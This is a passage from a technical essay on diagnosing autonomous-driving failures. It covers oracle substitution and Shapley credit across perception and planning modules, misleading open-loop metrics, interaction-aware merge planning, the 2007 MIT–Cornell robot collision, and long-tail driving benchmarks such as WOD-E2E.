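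The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, settles the credit by averaging over the orders. Perception gets (20 + 40)/2 = 30 and decisions get (50 + 70)/2 = 60. These add up to the 90 failures removed. With n modules, the credit for module i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of modules that leaves out i, and v(S) is the number of failures that disappear when the modules in S are perfect. Four modules require 16 sets of runs.

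The same method applies to the 100 failures in the first section, where many needed only one of two repairs. Correcting perception prevents 70 of the 100 failures if done first and 40 if done second, so perception is credited with the average, 55, and decisions with the remaining 45.

The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit across a programme that will eventually repair every module, but it is less suitable for choosing the next project. A team that can make only one repair should compare 20 with 50, the gains when the other module stays as it is. That comparison still assumes the repair makes a module perfect, whereas a year of work may remove only a tenth of its errors. Engineers can test smaller improvements by correcting a random tenth of the errors and rerunning the scenes.

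### Two planners and two kinds of input

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. It used 220 short routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark, which runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator with artificial towns. The experiment involved two planners. PLUTO normally receives true object states and a map, while the other planner is part of VAD, an end-to-end model that works from cameras. The experimenters swapped the two planners' inputs and measured the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

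| Planner | Learned perception from cameras | True object states |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 44.3 | 48.8 |
| PLUTO | 61.4 | 64.7 |

Replacing learned perception with true states adds 3.4 points with PLUTO and 4.5 with VAD, an average of 3.9. Changing the planner from VAD to PLUTO adds 17.1 points with learned perception and 16.0 with true states, an average of 16.5. It hardly matters which module is replaced first, and changing the planner adds about four times as many points as replacing perception.

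But PLUTO is far from perfect. Even with true states, it scores well below HiP-AD, a camera-only model that scores 86.8 on the same routes. The remaining failures of a planner that good may have a quite different mix of causes.

The better planner may not have been better at reasoning, either. Three ordinary engineering changes raised VAD's score from 44.3 to 56.4. The experimenters had it predict positions instead of displacements, gave planning errors more weight in training, and made it ignore uncertain detections.

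The format of the true data mattered even more. Another planner, Diffusion Planner, scored 37.8 when given whole lanes and 58.8 when given lanes cropped to the area around the car. It samples the same number of points from every lane, so when a lane is long, few of its points are near the car. Both runs used true data, yet the difference between their scores is over five times the average gain from replacing learned perception.

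### Collisions with a single faulty module

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for failures caused by a single module and used oracle substitution to check the results. They tested Pylot, an open-source modular stack, in CARLA on a motorway merge, an exit ramp and two turns at uncontrolled junctions. Their program varied the weather and the movements of other vehicles to make the car crash. It kept a crash only if exactly one module had exceeded its error threshold in the last half second. They then reran each of these crashes with that module's output replaced by an oracle's.

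| Module | Crashes found (mean of three runs) | Replacement | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | True object positions | 89.2% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | Movements recorded in the original run | 89.3% |
| Planning | 71.7 | Immediate braking | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | Immediate braking | 100% |

The perception and prediction results support the diagnoses. The two scores of 100% are much weaker evidence, because immediate braking might also have prevented many of the crashes blamed on perception. The corrections also began at most half a second before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared for that long reduces speed by only about 8 mph, so many of these crashes were probably slow or glancing.

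The crash counts don't rank the modules by importance, because MoDitector searched for each module's failures separately. Two older programs that searched for any collision give a better idea of how often causes combine. Of the 363 collisions they found in Pylot, 237 did not fit the single-module pattern, usually because several modules had made errors. MoDitector discards such cases, although the order of repairs matters most in them.

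Wang and colleagues also added errors to 100 runs that had gone well. Moving each predicted position by up to 10 centimetres caused failures in about 1% of runs, and moving it by up to a metre caused failures in 45%. For perception, shifting or resizing the detected boxes by up to 10% caused failures in 3% of runs, and changes of up to 50% caused failures in 19%. Metres and percentages aren't comparable, so these results can't show which module is more fragile, but they confirm that most small errors don't affect the outcome.

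### Clean object tracks in nuPlan and interPlan

nuPlan, a closed-loop benchmark built from real driving logs, starts with the perception module already replaced. Planners receive object boxes and a map, and never process a camera image. PDM-Closed, the planner that won nuPlan's competition, scores 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenes, although it can only follow the centre of its lane and shift slightly to either side.

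*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder test made by adding obstacles, pedestrians, traffic or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. The planners were not trained on any of its 80 scenarios. A scenario scores zero if the car causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle. PDM-Closed fell to 42 overall. It scored 74 at edging around parked cars, 48 with jaywalkers, 18 at construction zones, 9 at overtaking and 0 at accident sites. In lane-change scenarios it scored 62 for driving safely, but it never reached the required lane. The learned planners scored 4 to 25 overall.

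These failures happened with clean object tracks, so a better detector would not have prevented them. A later result suggests that many were not failures of reasoning either. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed with hand-written rules that let it use neighbouring lanes, look for a new route at every step, favour paths that end nearer the destination, and relax some traffic rules when something blocks the way. This extended planner scored 72. A planner based on a small language model scored 40 by itself, and the two combined scored 74.

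So 30 of the 32 points gained came from giving the planner more manoeuvres and better ways to choose among them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in such benchmarks is geometric. However, they designed their rules after interPlan was released, so the score may overstate how well the rules would work in new situations. A planner that pulls out whenever its lane is blocked can pass an accident without inferring that the cars have crashed. It might also pull out around a queue at a red light because, like the Munich test van, it cannot tell a queue from an obstruction.

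The simulator causes some of the failures that remain after substitution. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 ordinary nuPlan scenes where PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 13, the simulation started the car off the road or too close to an obstacle. In 7, an object appeared suddenly in the car's path, and in another 8, simulated drivers behaved dangerously, for example by running a red light. Someone who only subtracted the perception failures would have blamed the planner for all 28 of these failures.

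### Experts and students in CARLA

CARLA researchers often train driving models in two stages. First they write an expert, a rule-based program that receives the simulator's true state. Then they train a student network to imitate the expert from sensor data. The gap between their scores reflects both the student's imperfect perception and its different planner, which is learned from examples.

PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) helps to separate the two differences because it is a learned planner that receives true object positions. It was tested on the same benchmarks as TFv6, the student in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025).

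| Test | TFv6: sensors, learned planner | PlanT 2.0: true objects, learned planner | Expert: true state, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 86.8% | 83.8% | 92.3–96.6% |
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 62 | 74.7 | 73 |
| Town13, with training data from that town | 14.7 | 28.6 | 58.5–61.6 |
| Town13, without such data | 4.0 | 13.4 | 58.5–61.6 |

Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long, Longest6's are 1.5 to 2 kilometres, and Town13's average 12.4 kilometres. The Town13 scores are driving scores adjusted for distance. The ranges for the expert come from different versions or evaluations.

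On the short routes, PlanT 2.0 did no better with true object positions than the sensor-based student. On Longest6, true positions were enough for it to match the expert. In Town13, it closed about three-tenths of the gap between student and expert when both networks had trained on the town, and about a sixth when neither had. Most of the gap in Town13 therefore remained after perception errors were removed. These results cover only one order of substitution. To calculate a Shapley value, we would also need to run the expert's rules on detected objects. The two networks also differ in design and training data.

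Part of the apparent perception gap comes from the expert's demonstrations. An expert that brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the student's cameras teaches the student to brake for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues made their expert ignore objects outside the student's view and drive more cautiously in the dark and in heavy rain. Trained on this expert's driving, an earlier student improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 with no change to its sensors or design. Better sensing also helped. Adding lidar to a camera-only version of TFv6 raised its score from 43 to 52, though results with lidar varied by about 7 points between training runs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to imitation learning, because a student that drifts off course has few examples of how to recover.

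Gerstenecker and colleagues studied why PlanT 2.0 fails even though its inputs are correct. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign in the road but removed the cones behind it, the planner drove straight at the sign. It had learned to react to cones without connecting them to the space they blocked.

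They also turned the car slightly towards the oncoming lane while traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The expert starts to pull out only when the road is clear, so the network had learned to treat the car's angle as evidence of a clear road. Both faults are bad inferences from accurate inputs, so they count as failures of reasoning in the sense used here. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute them to a lack of variety in the training examples and recommend better data.

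A wider comparison seems to give perception a larger role, but mainly because of one doubtful result. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight systems on four sets of CARLA routes. The three best planners given true states averaged 72 to 75, against 53.6 for TF++, the best system using sensors. TF++ scored 2.5 on one set, Longest6, where it completed under 5% of the distance. Nguyen and colleagues report about 70% completion for the same model on a closely related version of those routes, so something may have gone wrong in the run. Without Longest6, TF++ averages 71 and the three planners 75 to 77.

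In single scenarios that required avoiding an obstacle, such as an accident or an opening car door, true states made almost no difference. The three planners scored 33 to 36 and TF++ scored 34.

### Why open-loop scores mislead

Running these substitutions on recordings would take less work than in simulation, but the results would mean very little on nuScenes, the dataset usually used for open-loop tests. The test would involve giving the planner hand-labelled objects and checking whether its path moves closer to the human driver's.

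*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a small network that received the car's own past path, speed and similar data, but no camera images or lidar. It planned about as well as models with full perception, and its average distance error was about 20% lower. A network without cameras or lidar would be useless on the road, but about three-quarters of nuScenes is simple straight driving, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025). If a car is doing 10 metres per second on a clear road, its speed is enough to predict that it will be about 30 metres further on in three seconds.

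Averaging the error over all scenes hides rare failures. If a network fails to stop in one scene in 100, and each failure puts its path 15 metres from the human driver's, the average error rises by only 15 centimetres.

Models that do receive camera images can learn the same shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that nuScenes models given the car's own motion rely mainly on it and make little use of perception. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, setting VAD's speed input to zero raised its error by more than 800%. Perfect object positions would barely change the score of a model that ignores objects, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that its perception was good enough. Naumann and colleagues left the car's past path out of their network's inputs because it reveals so much about its future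 path.

This also limits what we can learn from a well-known early experiment. In 2023 UniAD's designers trained versions of the model without some of its tasks, such as tracking, mapping or forecasting. The complete model planned best, which they took as evidence that each task helps planning. But they measured planning open-loop on nuScenes. In Nguyen and colleagues' closed-loop results for Town13, UniAD completed 1.4% of the route on average. Removing a task and retraining also measures what the task contributes now, whereas oracle substitution measures what a perfect version would add.

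Newer tests on recorded data have reduced the problem to varying degrees. On NAVSIM, which rates planned paths for collisions and progress, a blind network scores 65.6 and Nguyen and colleagues' camera model scores 86.4. On Waymo's collection of rare scenes, where human raters judge the paths, the blind network scores 7.31, the camera model 7.76 and the human driver 8.10.

### What perfect perception leaves out

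A simulator's object list is perfect only for the things it includes. The planner PlanT 2.0 receives no fences, so it repeatedly hit them on narrow rural roads while making room for oncoming vehicles. It also receives no pedestrians who are standing still. Gerstenecker and colleagues excluded them because the planner would otherwise wait for a standing pedestrian to cross, while the simulator waited for the car to come closer before making the pedestrian move. As a result, the planner can't infer that a person standing at the kerb may step out.

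The list also leaves out much of what objects mean. At interPlan's accident sites, the planner receives only stationary, overlapping boxes. Hallgarten and colleagues say that understanding that these vehicles have collided takes sophisticated reasoning. A human driver would also see cues such as broken glass, hazard lights and people standing in the road. A score of zero at these sites is therefore partly due to the interface removing such evidence.

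*Bench2Drive-Plan* added a front camera image to five planners that already had true object states, as a rough test of how much those states omit. The image slightly lowered the scores of four of the five planners in CARLA, but in NAVSIM, which uses real photographs, it raised the scores of three of the five by 0.9 to 6.9 points. CARLA's artificial images may contain little information beyond the object states. If so, experiments in CARLA will underestimate what better perception could contribute on real streets.

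Perfect perception can also give the planner too much information. In a simulation of the Santa Monica collision, the true object list would include the girl while she was still behind the parked vehicle. The car would brake early and avoid hitting her, and we would attribute the improvement to better perception, although no sensor on the car could have detected her. A fairer oracle would remove hidden objects from the list, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for their expert. The planner would then have to slow down because of the school and the queue of cars, so the test would measure its reasoning about hidden hazards.

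In the example of the police officer at the red light, an engineer could simulate the scene twice, each time giving the planner an accurate list of objects. The officer would be listed as "pedestrian in road" in the first run and as "police officer, waving this car through" in the second. If the car goes only in the second run, it stays at the line in the first because the list lacks the officer's role and gesture.

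## When other drivers react to the car's plan

Other drivers react to what the car does, which makes a perfect prediction module hard to build in simulation. Their reactions also cause a failure on the road that more accurate forecasting does not fix. Many stacks predict first and plan second. The prediction module takes the scene x (the map, the positions and the last few seconds of movement) and outputs p(y | x), the probability of each action y that another driver may take. The planner then looks for a path that suits this forecast. A conditional forecast, p(y | x, u), gives the probability of y if the car follows plan u, so the system cannot compute it until the planner has proposed a plan.

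### A merge that never happens

In an invented example, a car has to move into a lane of dense traffic. A completed merge is worth 10, a conflict costs 15, and waiting is worth nothing. If q is the probability that the driver behind the gap yields, merging is worth

10q − 15(1 − q) = 25q − 15

so the car needs q to be above 60%. The prediction module forecasts 30%, which makes merging worth −7.5, and the car waits. It gets the same forecast for the next driver and the one after, so it waits for as long as the traffic stays dense.

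Now suppose the chance that the other driver yields would rise to 80% if the car signalled and edged over. Merging this way is worth 5, but the planner never receives the 80% figure because the forecast was made before there was a plan to condition it on. If the chance of yielding after the car edges over is actually only 40%, the same merge loses 5.

The forecast in the waiting car's log would look accurate, because the software predicted that most drivers wouldn't make room for a car that stayed in its lane, and they didn't.

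### Why recordings can't settle the number

The obvious repair is to learn p(y | x, u) from recordings of human drivers. Suppose 1,000 recorded encounters look like this:

| Merging driver | Encounters | Other driver made room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edged over | 210 | 168 | 80% |
| Stayed put | 790 | 132 | 17% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The recordings fit two explanations. One is that edging over persuades drivers to make room, in which case a robot that does it should be let in 80% of the time. The other is that 300 drivers were going to make room anyway, and the merging drivers noticed a wave or a slight slowing and accepted 168 of these offers. In that case edging over has no effect, and a robot that tries it on everyone will be let in 30% of the time and lose 7.5 on average.

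The planner needs the quantity that statisticians write as p(y | x, do(u)), where "do" means that the car imposes the action instead of observing that someone took it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows how a model that confuses the two treats its own action as evidence about the past, as if edging over proved that the other driver had already offered a gap. The model avoids this confusion if it observes the hidden factor directly, so a perception module that reports the other driver's wave would improve the conditional forecast. A module that reports only positions and speeds leaves the model open to the error. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) works through a left turn at a junction and warns that conditioning on an action inside a model does not establish how the world would respond to it.

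### The frozen robot

Robots in crowds had the waiting problem before cars did. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. They argued that the problem has little to do with how accurate or uncertain the forecast of each person is, because people get through crowds by making room for one another. Earlier work had tried to fix the problem by improving those forecasts.

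If a car needs a four-second gap and drivers follow each other at two seconds, even a perfect forecast of what those drivers will do while the car waits contains no usable gap. A better forecaster would only increase the system's confidence that the car has to wait.

Their remedy was to forecast everyone's path jointly, including the robot's, so that the forecast accounts for people making room for it. This assumes that other people will do their share to avoid a collision. Pedestrians at walking pace usually can, but a driver at motorway speed has less time to react and may be looking at a phone.

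### Leaders, followers and games

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, put the car's influence into the planner explicitly. They model the human driver as someone who picks the best response h* to the car's plan:

h*(x, u) = argmax_h w · φ(x, u, h)

Here φ is a list of hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the lane edge and to the other car, and w gives their weights. The weights come from people driving in a simulator, as Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*. The car then chooses the u that gives it the best result once the human has responded. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other follows.

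Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication, although nobody programmed the car to do it. The car merges ahead of a driver to slow them down, or backs up slightly at a junction so that the other driver goes first. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes a driving-simulator study in which the car did better on its own objective when it planned for people's reactions than when it treated them as moving obstacles. A better score on that objective doesn't necessarily mean that traffic went better for everyone.

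A driver who hasn't noticed the car won't respond to its plan, and one who has noticed may refuse to give way. A planner that counts on the follower to respond sensibly will be too aggressive in both cases.

Other game-theoretic planners drop the fixed leader and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. This assumes that drivers are rational and that their goals are known. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (2020) relaxes the second assumption by estimating each person's disposition during the encounter. But a merge typically has two equilibria, since either the car or the other driver can go first while the other yields, and the theory alone does not determine which will occur. If each picks the equilibrium that favours them, they collide. Computation also grows rapidly with the number of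 vehicles, and real drivers are often inconsistent, as Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*.

A car doesn't have to run the models that need the most computation all the time. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021) let a simulated car switch between a model in which people carry on as before, one in which they pursue their own goals and ignore the car, and one in which the car influences them. The car performed about as well as it did when it always used the best model, with much less computation.

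### Keeping a way back

The merge example so far forces the car to commit before it knows how the driver will react. A contingency planner chooses an opening move together with a different continuation for each reaction. If u₀ is the opening move, u₁ the continuation and V the value of the outcome, it solves

max over u₀ of Σ_y p(y | x, u₀) × [ max over u₁ of V(u₀, u₁, y) ]

The inner maximum comes after the reaction y, so the car can respond to what it has learned.

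Suppose the car edges over, which subtracts 1 from the value of the maneuver, then merges if the driver slows and backs off otherwise. At a 40% chance of yielding, this is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, compared with −5 for committing. If the car misreads one reaction in ten, the value falls to 1.7, because it sometimes pulls in front of a driver who isn't yielding. At a 30% chance of yielding, with no misreadings, the value is 2. Edging over first is therefore worthwhile under either explanation of the recordings above, so the planner doesn't need to determine whether it persuades drivers to yield or only reveals which ones were already willing.

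*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, separates passive contingency planning, which takes the probability of each branch from an outside forecast, from active contingency planning, in which those probabilities depend on the car's own moves. A passive planner prepares for a driver who yields but doesn't account for how the car's moves could make yielding more likely. Both kinds rely on the driver doing one of the things the planner prepared for, and on the car still being able to retreat. Near the end of a slip road, the car may be unable to retreat, and a driver who slows and then changes their mind can leave it halfway across the line.

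### Two robots at a junction in 2007

In November 2007, driverless cars from MIT and Cornell collided during the Urban Challenge, a race in California run by DARPA, the American military research agency. It was one of the earliest collisions between full-sized driverless vehicles, and neither car had a usable forecast of the other. The two teams pooled their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) describes the sequence of events from inside both cars.

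Cornell's car, Skynet, reached the junction first but entered it in fits and starts, because small changes in how it perceived some concrete barriers kept making its path appear blocked. It then reversed in response to a phantom obstacle in its lane. A human driver might have taken this as an invitation to go first, which is what reversing means in Sadigh and colleagues' planner, although Skynet was not trying to yield.

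MIT's car, Talos, pulled out to pass Skynet. Talos's software reported an object as moving only if its speed was above 3 metres per second, because a changing viewpoint can make walls and parked cars appear to move. Skynet set off again at about 1.5 metres per second, so Talos treated it as a cluster of stationary objects and did not predict its motion. Talos then turned right to line up with its lane, close in front of Skynet. Skynet's software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane boundaries the software had drawn. It began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before the cars touched.

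Fletcher and colleagues blame a mixture of perception errors, failure to anticipate intent, and too much weight on staying within lanes. They also found a bug that had made Talos's lane 3 metres too wide. Without the bug, Talos would have queued. It would also have helped Talos to infer that a car in the middle of a junction may move. Several other teams kept a "was moving" flag on vehicles that had stopped. A conditional forecast, which is much more complex than that inference, would not have helped on its own, because a prediction module does not predict how a stationary object will react. Earlier in the race, a human driver following another team's robot had mounted the kerb to avoid driving in front of the paused Skynet.

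A near miss half an hour before the collision is a better example of two drivers waiting on each other. Talos stopped to yield to another robot, Odin, and Odin stopped too. Talos's software calculated that Odin, having stopped, would never arrive, so Talos set off. Odin also set off, and Talos had to brake and swerve. Each car had changed the situation for the other by stopping, but Talos had no way to represent that Odin might be waiting for it.

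### Accurate forecasts and good driving

If reactions matter this much, a forecaster's accuracy on recordings should be a poor guide to how well a car drives with it. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* with eight forecasters and two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT. They measured each forecaster's average position error on a fixed set of recordings from a simulator, then had the planners drive using its forecasts in the same simulator, among vehicles that reacted to the car. They scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness.

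Error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with the less accurate forecasters, though not by a reliable margin. Error measured during the drive correlated strongly with performance for both planners. Tran and colleagues call this difference a dynamics gap. The forecast influences the car, and the car influences the other drivers, so each forecaster has to predict slightly different traffic.

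They attribute 77.0% of the mismatch to this gap when using RVO and 70.3% when using DESPOT. These percentages are shares of a change in correlation, and they overlap with the shares attributed to other causes. For example, allowing a forecaster to predict several futures accounts for 70% of the same mismatch with RVO. Eight forecasters is also a small sample for measuring a correlation, and all of them received true object positions.

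The simplest forecasting models produced the best driving. In real-time simulation, the best model extended each vehicle's path at constant speed, and it did well partly because it took only a thousandth of a second to run. When every model had thirty times as long, a constant-acceleration model came first, ahead of two neural networks designed to capture interaction. So modelling how vehicles affect one another is not enough if the planner can't use the result.

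### Merges and left turns in closed loop

Mustafa and colleagues compared ways of connecting the two modules while keeping the modules almost unchanged. All five planners use the same learned forecaster, SMART, and the same method of sampling many candidate paths and weighting them by cost. The planners drove in nuPlan among simulated drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative, with 20 runs per scenario.

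| How the planner uses forecasts | Lane merges completed | On-ramp collisions | Left-turn collisions | Left-turn deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then plan | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Conditioned on the previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Conditioned on each candidate, one response kept | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Conditioned on each candidate, probabilities fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
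| Active: probabilities change as the encounter unfolds | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The three partly conditioned planners behave much like the bold car in the invented merge. They complete more merges than predict-then-plan but collide more often on the ramp, because they predict that uncooperative drivers will yield. The active planner calculates how the other driver's response to a candidate path would narrow the possibilities over the next few seconds. A path that prompts a clear response early has a lower estimated risk, so the car tends to probe without a separate instruction.

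The samples are small. The merge rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests 16 counted runs for each planner, with 12 successes for the active planner and 6 for predict-then-plan. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 14. No collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The simulated drivers also follow a formula with adjustable cooperativeness, while real drivers can be uncooperative in more ways.

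### Joint planners given perfect forecasts

Other methods combine prediction and planning in one system. GameFormer predicts the paths of all vehicles together, including the car's own, and refines them over several rounds. This can fail when other drivers don't have the intentions the model assumes. DTPP builds a tree of possible paths for the car and predicts how other drivers would respond to each branch.

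Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave such planners the true responses of the simulated traffic. These are their scores on interPlan, the benchmark of rare and interactive scenes:

| Planner | Own forecasts | Perfect forecasts | No forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
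| GameFormer | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

All four did worse with perfect forecasts than with their own. DTPP collided less often, though, so it must have lost points elsewhere, perhaps on progress or required lane changes. It also learned its path scoring alongside its own imperfect forecasts, so the scoring may not suit better forecasts, as with the planner tuned to a faulty detector.

A better choice of manoeuvres helped, as in Ghosh and colleagues' work on the same benchmark. Distelzweig and colleagues started from PDM-Closed, which assumes that everyone else keeps a constant speed. Adding candidate paths into neighbouring lanes raised the interPlan score from 42 to 64, while adding the same number of paths within the car's own lane raised it only to 43. A planner has to propose lane changes before it can benefit from predicting that another driver would allow them.

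### Traffic that reacts in the wrong way

These scores depend on how the simulated drivers behave. nuPlan's reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. These drivers brake for any car that gets in front of them, but at a junction they may take the right of way as if the car under test weren't there. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced this traffic with vehicles whose reactions are learned from data, then rescored the same planners.

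| Scenes and driver | Formula traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, recorded human path | 75.9 | 94.3 |
| Random scenes, PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Hard scenes, recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| Hard scenes, PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 |

PDM-Closed scores higher than the path a human drove when a formula controls the other vehicles, but lower when a learned model controls them, by 19 points in the hard scenes. The learned model probably gives the human path some advantage, since it was trained on human driving. Even so, a ranking that reverses when the other drivers change is a poor basis for judging which planner handles people better.

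Reinforcement learning is more exposed to this problem than any other method. It can work without a separate forecast. The software drives in simulation, where it is rewarded for progress and penalized for conflicts, and gradually adopts the behavior that is rewarded. If it sometimes edges over and simulated drivers make room, it learns to edge over. Distelzweig and colleagues list the method's usual difficulties as the amount of driving it needs, the danger of trial and error, and the design of the reward. Fast simulators ease the first two, but they don't make the simulated drivers realistic. Software trained against the formula above could learn to cut in as if every driver will brake, and to approach junctions as if none will give way.

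### Missing reasoning or the wrong interface?

Yu and colleagues write that merging often calls for game-theoretic reasoning. A car is reasoning when it edges over, watches whether a driver slows, and acts accordingly, and the car that waits forever cannot do this.

But Mustafa and colleagues' experiment repaired the connection between modules. All five planners used the same forecaster, and merges doubled when the planner could get a forecast for each candidate path and account for information it would gain on the way. Distelzweig and colleagues got their gain from a longer list of manoeuvres. If an engineer added a powerful language model to the prediction module and left the one-way interface unchanged, the model might correctly predict that this driver would yield to a car that edged over, but the planner would still receive the 30% figure.

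Once the interface is right, the system still has to infer how a particular driver will respond to a particular move. The three planners that collided on the ramp had conditional forecasts and relied on them too much. Waymo's school bus fault also began with a misjudgement of the car's effect on another driver. Yu and colleagues leave scalable models of implicit social negotiation to future work, so explicit reasoning does not yet offer a solution.

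An engineer can tell these cases apart after a failed merge by running the forecaster twice, once with the car staying in its lane and once with it edging over. If the two forecasts are identical although real drivers respond to the difference, either the forecaster isn't receiving the car's plan or the plan has no effect on its output. If the forecast for edging over is accurate and the car still waited, the planner is at fault, and may never have generated that option. The results suggest poor inference about the other driver only if the forecast changes with the plan and is still wrong. Even then, the cause may be that perception did not report the driver's wave.

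## Tests built from rare driving situations

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and a certain event happens once in a million miles on average. The fleet should expect 4 encounters a week, or about 200 a year. The chance of at least one in any given week is

P = 1 − e^(−4) ≈ 98%

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet the same event about once in 83 years.

Such events barely affect average scores. If there were a thousand kinds of event, each this rare, the fleet would encounter 4,000 a week. Software that handled 99% of them would still fail 40 times a week, but that is one failure per 100,000 miles, so its average score over all driving would be almost perfect. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen miles would contain about one of these events, and only about one test in a hundred would include a failure.

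Researchers therefore build tests entirely from unusual scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's collection of such scenes. In March 2026, Wagner and colleagues released KITScenes LongTail, which was recorded in south-west Germany. nuReasoning, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the driverless-car developer Motional, followed in May.

| | WOD-E2E | KITScenes LongTail | nuReasoning |
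|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | 1,000 scenes of 9 seconds | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds |
| Test scenes | 1,505 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Camera views | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Other data | Past path and speed; left, right or straight on | Past path; an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right" | Past path and speed; a route command; lidar, maps and object labels |
| Required output | Path for the next 5 seconds | Path for the next 5 seconds; from reasoning models, also actions and reasons | Path for the next 5 seconds, or answers to questions about the scene |
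| Human contribution | Ratings of three paths per scene | Experts' reasons for the driver's actions | Checks on reasoning labels drafted by an AI model |

### How the scenes were chosen

Waymo started from 6,391,012 miles of driving. Automatic rules and a language-model search cut this to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for its public challenge, gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures. If the segments average 25 mph, a qualifying scene occurs about every 430 miles, or every two weeks for our 12,000-mile driver. As a group, these scenes are therefore far more common than one in a million, though some of them may be that rare. One example in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* is a car driving against traffic at 70 mph.

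For nuReasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of front-camera clips from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed those rated 5 or higher and accepted 82% of them. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, says the clips came from 10,000 hours of human driving, so they make up about 1% of it. Only 0.4% of the final clips, about 80, are rated 9 or 10. Work zones account for 42.8% of the training clips.

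KITScenes LongTail defines rarity more loosely. Besides accidents, road closures and construction zones, it includes whatever is uncommon in nuScenes, such as overtaking above 100 km/h and night driving, although night driving isn't rare on the road.

Because of these choices, both collections lean towards hazards that a person or software had already detected, and may understate how often perception is at fault. Waymo's automatic rules rely on labels from its own detection, tracking and prediction software, so they can't find an object that the software missed, although the language-model search might. Huang and colleagues keep only clips in which something unusual changed how the recorded car drove, which probably excludes hazards that the driver failed to notice.

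### How a path earns its score

On WOD-E2E, trained raters pick three different paths for each critical moment and mark them out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path gets the mark of a rated path if it is close enough to it after 3 and 5 seconds. At 25 mph or more, close enough after 5 seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways. Outside that zone the mark becomes

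mark × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path, as a multiple of the tolerance. A path 8.6 metres behind one marked 10 gets 6.4, and at about 10 metres it reaches the minimum score of 4.

Waymo says it widened the lengthways tolerance because depth estimates from cameras are uncertain. Waymo therefore designed the score not to penalise one kind of perception error. A path that stops 5 metres beyond the rated one can get full marks even if a pedestrian was standing in those 5 metres.

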